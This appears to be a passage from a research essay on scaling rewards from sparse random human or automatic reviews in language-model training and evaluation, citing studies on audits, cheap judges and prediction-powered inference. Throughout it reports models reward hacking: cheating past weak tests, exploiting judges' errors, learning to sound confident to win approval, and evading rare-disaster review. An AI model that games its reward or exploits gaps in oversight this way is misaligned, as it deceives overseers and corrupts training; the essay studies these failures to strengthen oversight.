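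As in counterfactual oversight, a prediction replaces the human verdict, so the agent can benefit from the predictor's mistakes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared training on predicted rewards with training on the true ones. Predicted rewards sometimes worked better at first. But if training on them continued long enough, the true reward stopped rising sooner than it did with training on the true rewards, and it could fall.

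*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a defence related to amplification. A language model solved mathematics problems while a critic attacked its solutions, and a weaker model judged between them. Without the critic, the solver quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors. With the critic, the judge remained accurate throughout training, and the method recovered 45% of the performance gap. Because the final judge was a model, the experiment did not test occasional human review.

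### Correcting the prediction with real reviews

Random reviews can correct a cheap prediction without replacing it. Let m be the predicted reward for an answer, r the reward a reviewer would give it, and p the chance of review. The corrected reward is

m + (I/p)(r − m),

where I is 1 if the reviewer judges the answer and 0 otherwise. Since I is 1 with probability p, the average is m + (r − m), or r. This is true however bad the prediction is, provided that m doesn't depend on the draw. Setting m to zero gives the ordinary scaled reward, r/p.

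A good prediction greatly reduces the noise. For a given answer, the variance caused by the draw is

((1 − p)/p)(r − m)².

Suppose the reviewer would give an answer a score of 1 and p is 1%. With m = 0, the variance is 99, as it was for a scaled reward of $1. With m = 0.9, the reward is 10.9 if the answer is reviewed and 0.9 otherwise, and the variance is 0.99.

The same prediction is harmful if the reviewer would give the answer a 0. The answer then earns −89.1 if reviewed and 0.9 otherwise, with a variance of about 80. Without the prediction, it would earn zero either way, with no variance.

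A cheap judge has to be fairly accurate to be worth using. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with people in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between two answers. If its choices are treated as predictions of 0 or 1, they are off by 1 in the other 31.66%, and the average variance at a review rate of p = 1% is about 31. Always predicting 0.5 would give a variance of about 25 without a judge. Predicting 0.68 for the answer GPT-5.2 prefers and 0.32 for the other would reduce it to about 21.

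The developer can also multiply m by a weight λ wherever it appears in the formula. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), estimates of this type remain unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable choice guarantees that using the prediction does not make the estimate worse. For a useless judge, that choice would be zero.

### How noise affects training

A person who dislikes risk may change a report to avoid a 1% chance of a large loss. Standard training algorithms don't adjust for risk in this way. In their simplest form, they make each answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward, so noisy rewards with the right average still move the model in the right direction on average. But a single step can move the model far in the wrong direction. Developers can limit this by using more answers per step or taking smaller steps, but both slow training.

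Suppose a model can answer in two styles, and reviewers would approve 60% of answers in the first style and 50% in the second. The table shows how many answers in each style the model must produce before the expected difference in average reward reaches two standard errors. The cheap judge in the last row gives each answer a 0.9 or 0.1 probability of approval, and the outcome it considers more likely matches the reviewers' verdict 90% of the time.

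| Reward | Review probability | Answers per style | Reviews per style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's verdict | 100% | 196 | 196 |
| Scaled verdict, no prediction | 1% | 43,800 | 438 |
| Corrected, always predicting 0.5 | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Corrected, with the cheap judge | 1% | 7,300 | 73 |

Merely predicting one half for every answer brings the number of reviews back to about what full review requires. Using the cheap judge instead cuts that number by nearly two-thirds. But the model must still write 37 times as many answers as under full review, so the method makes sense only when answers are much cheaper to produce than to review.

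Some training algorithms also undo the scaling. If a developer caps every reward at 10, a 1% chance of a reward of 100 becomes a 1% chance of 10, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.1.

Normalization can have a similar effect. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the group has 16 answers, and the reviewer checks only one and approves it. If that answer earns 100 and the others zero, the normalized rewards are 3.75 and −0.25. The normalized rewards are the same if it earns 1, so the multiplier has no effect.

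Li and colleagues saw this problem in their arithmetic task, where small models had learned to cheat. With scaled penalties, cheating fell to 0.82% of answers when they did not divide by the standard deviation, but stayed at 19.06% when they did. Each figure comes from a single run.

Penalizing a cheat that an audit catches can make uncaught cheats more likely. In a group of eight answers with four cheats and four honest failures, a large penalty for one caught cheat lowers the group's average. The three uncaught cheats are then well above average, so the algorithm makes them more likely. Developers can avoid this by normalizing the rewards before scaling them. They calculate the normalized rewards with and without an audit, then divide the difference by the probability of the audit.

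### Random checks in training runs

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain why some independent checks are necessary when an automatic test supplies the reward. Every answer that passes the test might be right, or some might be wrong. The test would give the same results in both cases, so the training records would also be the same, and no analysis of them could show the developer which case is true.

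They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a test that looked at only the last two digits. After 20 rounds, 99.4% of the answers passed but only 2.2% were right. When they audited every passing answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% were right. Auditing each passing answer with a probability of 25% worked almost as well, with 95.2% right.

The correction makes the errors found by audits less likely, but leaves out any part of that change that would alter the overall pass rate. If the test never rejects a right answer and the pass rate stays the same, fewer passing errors means more right answers. The method may be fragile in larger models. When Li and colleagues tried the original version on their arithmetic task, it ruined the model within one step, so they had to modify the method.

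Their programming task shows the effect of scaling more directly. At the start of training, about a quarter of the model's answers were cheats. When they audited a random third of the passing answers and applied a fixed penalty for each cheat they caught, the cheating rate was 36% to 52% near the end of training, compared with 53% without audits. When they instead audited each group of answers with a probability of one-third and scaled up the correction, the rate fell below 2% in two runs and to 3.4% in a third run.

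The difference was just as large with fewer audits. At a 10% audit rate, fixed penalties left cheating at 40% and 45% in two runs, even though the audits targeted the groups where each check should have been most useful. Random audits at the same rate with scaled corrections reduced cheating to 0.82% in the one run that used them. In the arithmetic task, however, noise made scaled corrections less accurate than a less random design.

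Neither paper used human reviewers. The audits were automatic and assumed to be always correct. Li and colleagues point out that their stronger check was practical to run on every answer, so they limited the audits only for the experiment.

Another design reserves the expensive checks for doubtful answers. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a model proposed changes to machine-learning programs, and the expensive check was testing each change. The whole of training was limited to 10,000 tests. Testing all 256 proposals per step reached this limit in about 40 steps. When a critic's confident predictions replaced tests, only 36.3% of the proposals needed testing, and training could continue for about 110 steps. The average score on new tasks rose from 19.57 to 25.21 for a smaller model and from 19.29 to 24.55 for a larger one.

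These gains don't require scaling, but the method doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If the critic rates a bad idea as good with high confidence, the model receives the reward and nobody runs the test. Testing a random 2% of the confident cases and multiplying each correction by 50 would remove this error on average. This would use about 3 of the 256 tests available at each step, though the large multiplier would add noise.

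### Measuring a model with few human verdicts

Scaling is easier to use for evaluating a model than for training it, because an evaluator can average over all the answers before drawing a conclusion. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The evaluator averages a cheap judge's scores over many answers, then corrects that average using the judge's average error on a small sample that people have also scored. When every answer is equally likely to be in the sample, the result is the corrected reward averaged over all the answers.

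Suppose 60% of a model's answers are good, and a cheap judge approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Using the judge alone would give an estimate of 65% good answers. Human review of 100 random answers gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Combining those 100 verdicts with the judge's scores on 10,000 other answers reduces the standard error to 3.3 points, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Reaching the same precision without the judge would take about 220 human verdicts.

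The savings can be smaller in practice. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, added Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments to 30 human annotations of search results. The standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as it would with 18 more annotations. In a working system, 100 human labels and two hours of an expert's time were enough to choose the best of three versions. A live comparison confirmed the choice, and daily sales rose by 4%.

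A bad judge can make the estimate much worse. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) estimated how often people preferred a model's answers to those of its rivals. With 100 human labels alone, the typical error was just under 4 percentage points. Adding a judge's raw scores increased it to about 70 points. Adjusting the scores to match the human labels fixed this, but the mean squared error was then only 2% lower than with human labels alone.

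Evaluators can also get more precise estimates by choosing which answers people review. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that the prediction's errors determine how much uncertainty remains. For example, an automated judge might typically be wrong by 0.1 on 900 easy answers and by 0.5 on 100 hard ones. With 100 reviews available, checking about 7% of the easy answers and 36% of the hard ones gives a little over half the variance of checking 10% of each. The evaluator must divide each correction by that answer's probability of review.

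Many of these methods assume that the choice of what to review doesn't depend on earlier verdicts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption for ranking language models, so evaluators can collect more comparisons between models whose order is still unclear.

### Rare disasters

A small random sample can miss the most serious errors. Suppose a system takes 100 million actions a year, of which 100 are disasters. At Christiano's review probability of 0.001%, the overseer reviews about 1,000 actions a year, with only a 0.1% chance that they include a disaster. Multiplying the penalty by 100,000 makes the average penalty correct, but it would arrive only about once in a thousand years, and until then the disasters would have no effect on training.

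A thousand clean reviews wouldn't be very reassuring either. The overseer could then be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of actions are disasters, a limit 3,000 times the true rate. Finding no noticeable difference between reviewed and unreviewed actions also isn't enough, because a difference of one action in a million is too small to notice.

An alarm that takes few resources to run would help. If it flagged 10,000 actions that included 90 of the 100 disasters, a review of 500 flagged actions chosen at random would find four or five. The other ten disasters would be among the unflagged actions, so the overseer would still have to check some of those. The alarm could also stop the system until somebody approved the flagged action. This would be safer than random review, which usually happens after the damage.

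A system might also avoid a disaster it has never seen by predicting that the overseer would object, as in the example of the boxes. This depends on the predictor being right about unusual cases, where it has the least evidence. Christiano raised this problem in *active learning for opaque predictors*, where he wrote that even an ideal predictor would make mistakes because past observations generally don't determine the next one. He left open how well his schemes would cope with even a minimal set of errors.

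### When the reviewer is wrong

Inverse-probability scaling reproduces the average effect of the reviewer's verdicts, including the wrong ones. If a reviewer approves 20% of bad answers, a bad answer receives an average reward of 0.2 whether the reviewer checks every answer or one in a hundred. But when only one in a hundred is checked, each mistaken approval gives a reward of 100 instead of 1. Among 1,000 bad answers, full review would produce about 200 mistaken approvals, give or take 13. A 1% sample would contain about ten reviews, of which zero to four could easily be mistaken.

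Using the cheap judge's prediction doesn't prevent this. If the prediction for a bad answer is 0.05 and the reviewer mistakenly approves the answer, the corrected reward is about 95. A second opinion could catch such a mistake, but seeking one only when the verdict and the prediction are far apart would push the final verdicts towards the prediction, because nobody would recheck the answers on which the reviewer and the cheap judge had made the same mistake.

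If reviewers' error rates are known, the developer can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for automatic tests. Suppose a reviewer approves 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. A reward of 1.14 for an approval and −0.29 for a rejection gives good answers an average of 1 and bad answers an average of 0. The surrogate scores in Replication Markets corrected for a faulty reference in the same way. At a review probability of 1%, the rewards scale to 114 and −29, so this correction adds to the noise.

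Cai and colleagues also describe a method that requires only the rate at which good answers are rejected, which they estimate through an appeals procedure. A human reviewer's error rates may be harder to estimate, because nobody has a better verdict to compare the reviewer's with. These rates can also change during training. If reviewers are more likely to approve bad answers that sound confident, the model will learn to sound confident, and the earlier estimate of the error rate will be too low. Li and colleagues warn that a strong check with blind spots would push a model towards those blind spots.

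*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some mistaken rewards don't hurt training, while others slow it even though they rank models correctly. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), inexpensive judges trained models that scored well on tasks with written marking criteria. But the researchers compared the judges with stronger models, not with people, and didn't specifically test whether the trained models had learned to exploit the judges' biases.

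Human reviewers also disagree with one another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes noisy and differing human judgments as the main source of uncertainty in this kind of training. Studies of partial review often leave out this disagreement. For example, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) simulated its audits on multiple-choice questions with known answers.

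With a fixed number of human judgments, asking one person about each of 300 answers usually reduces noise more than asking three people about each of 100, because the larger sample averages out differences between answers as well as between reviewers. But if every reviewer tends to miss the same subtle flaw, collecting more quick verdicts won't reveal it. It may then be better to review fewer answers and spend longer on each, which was one of Christiano's original reasons for asking people rarely.
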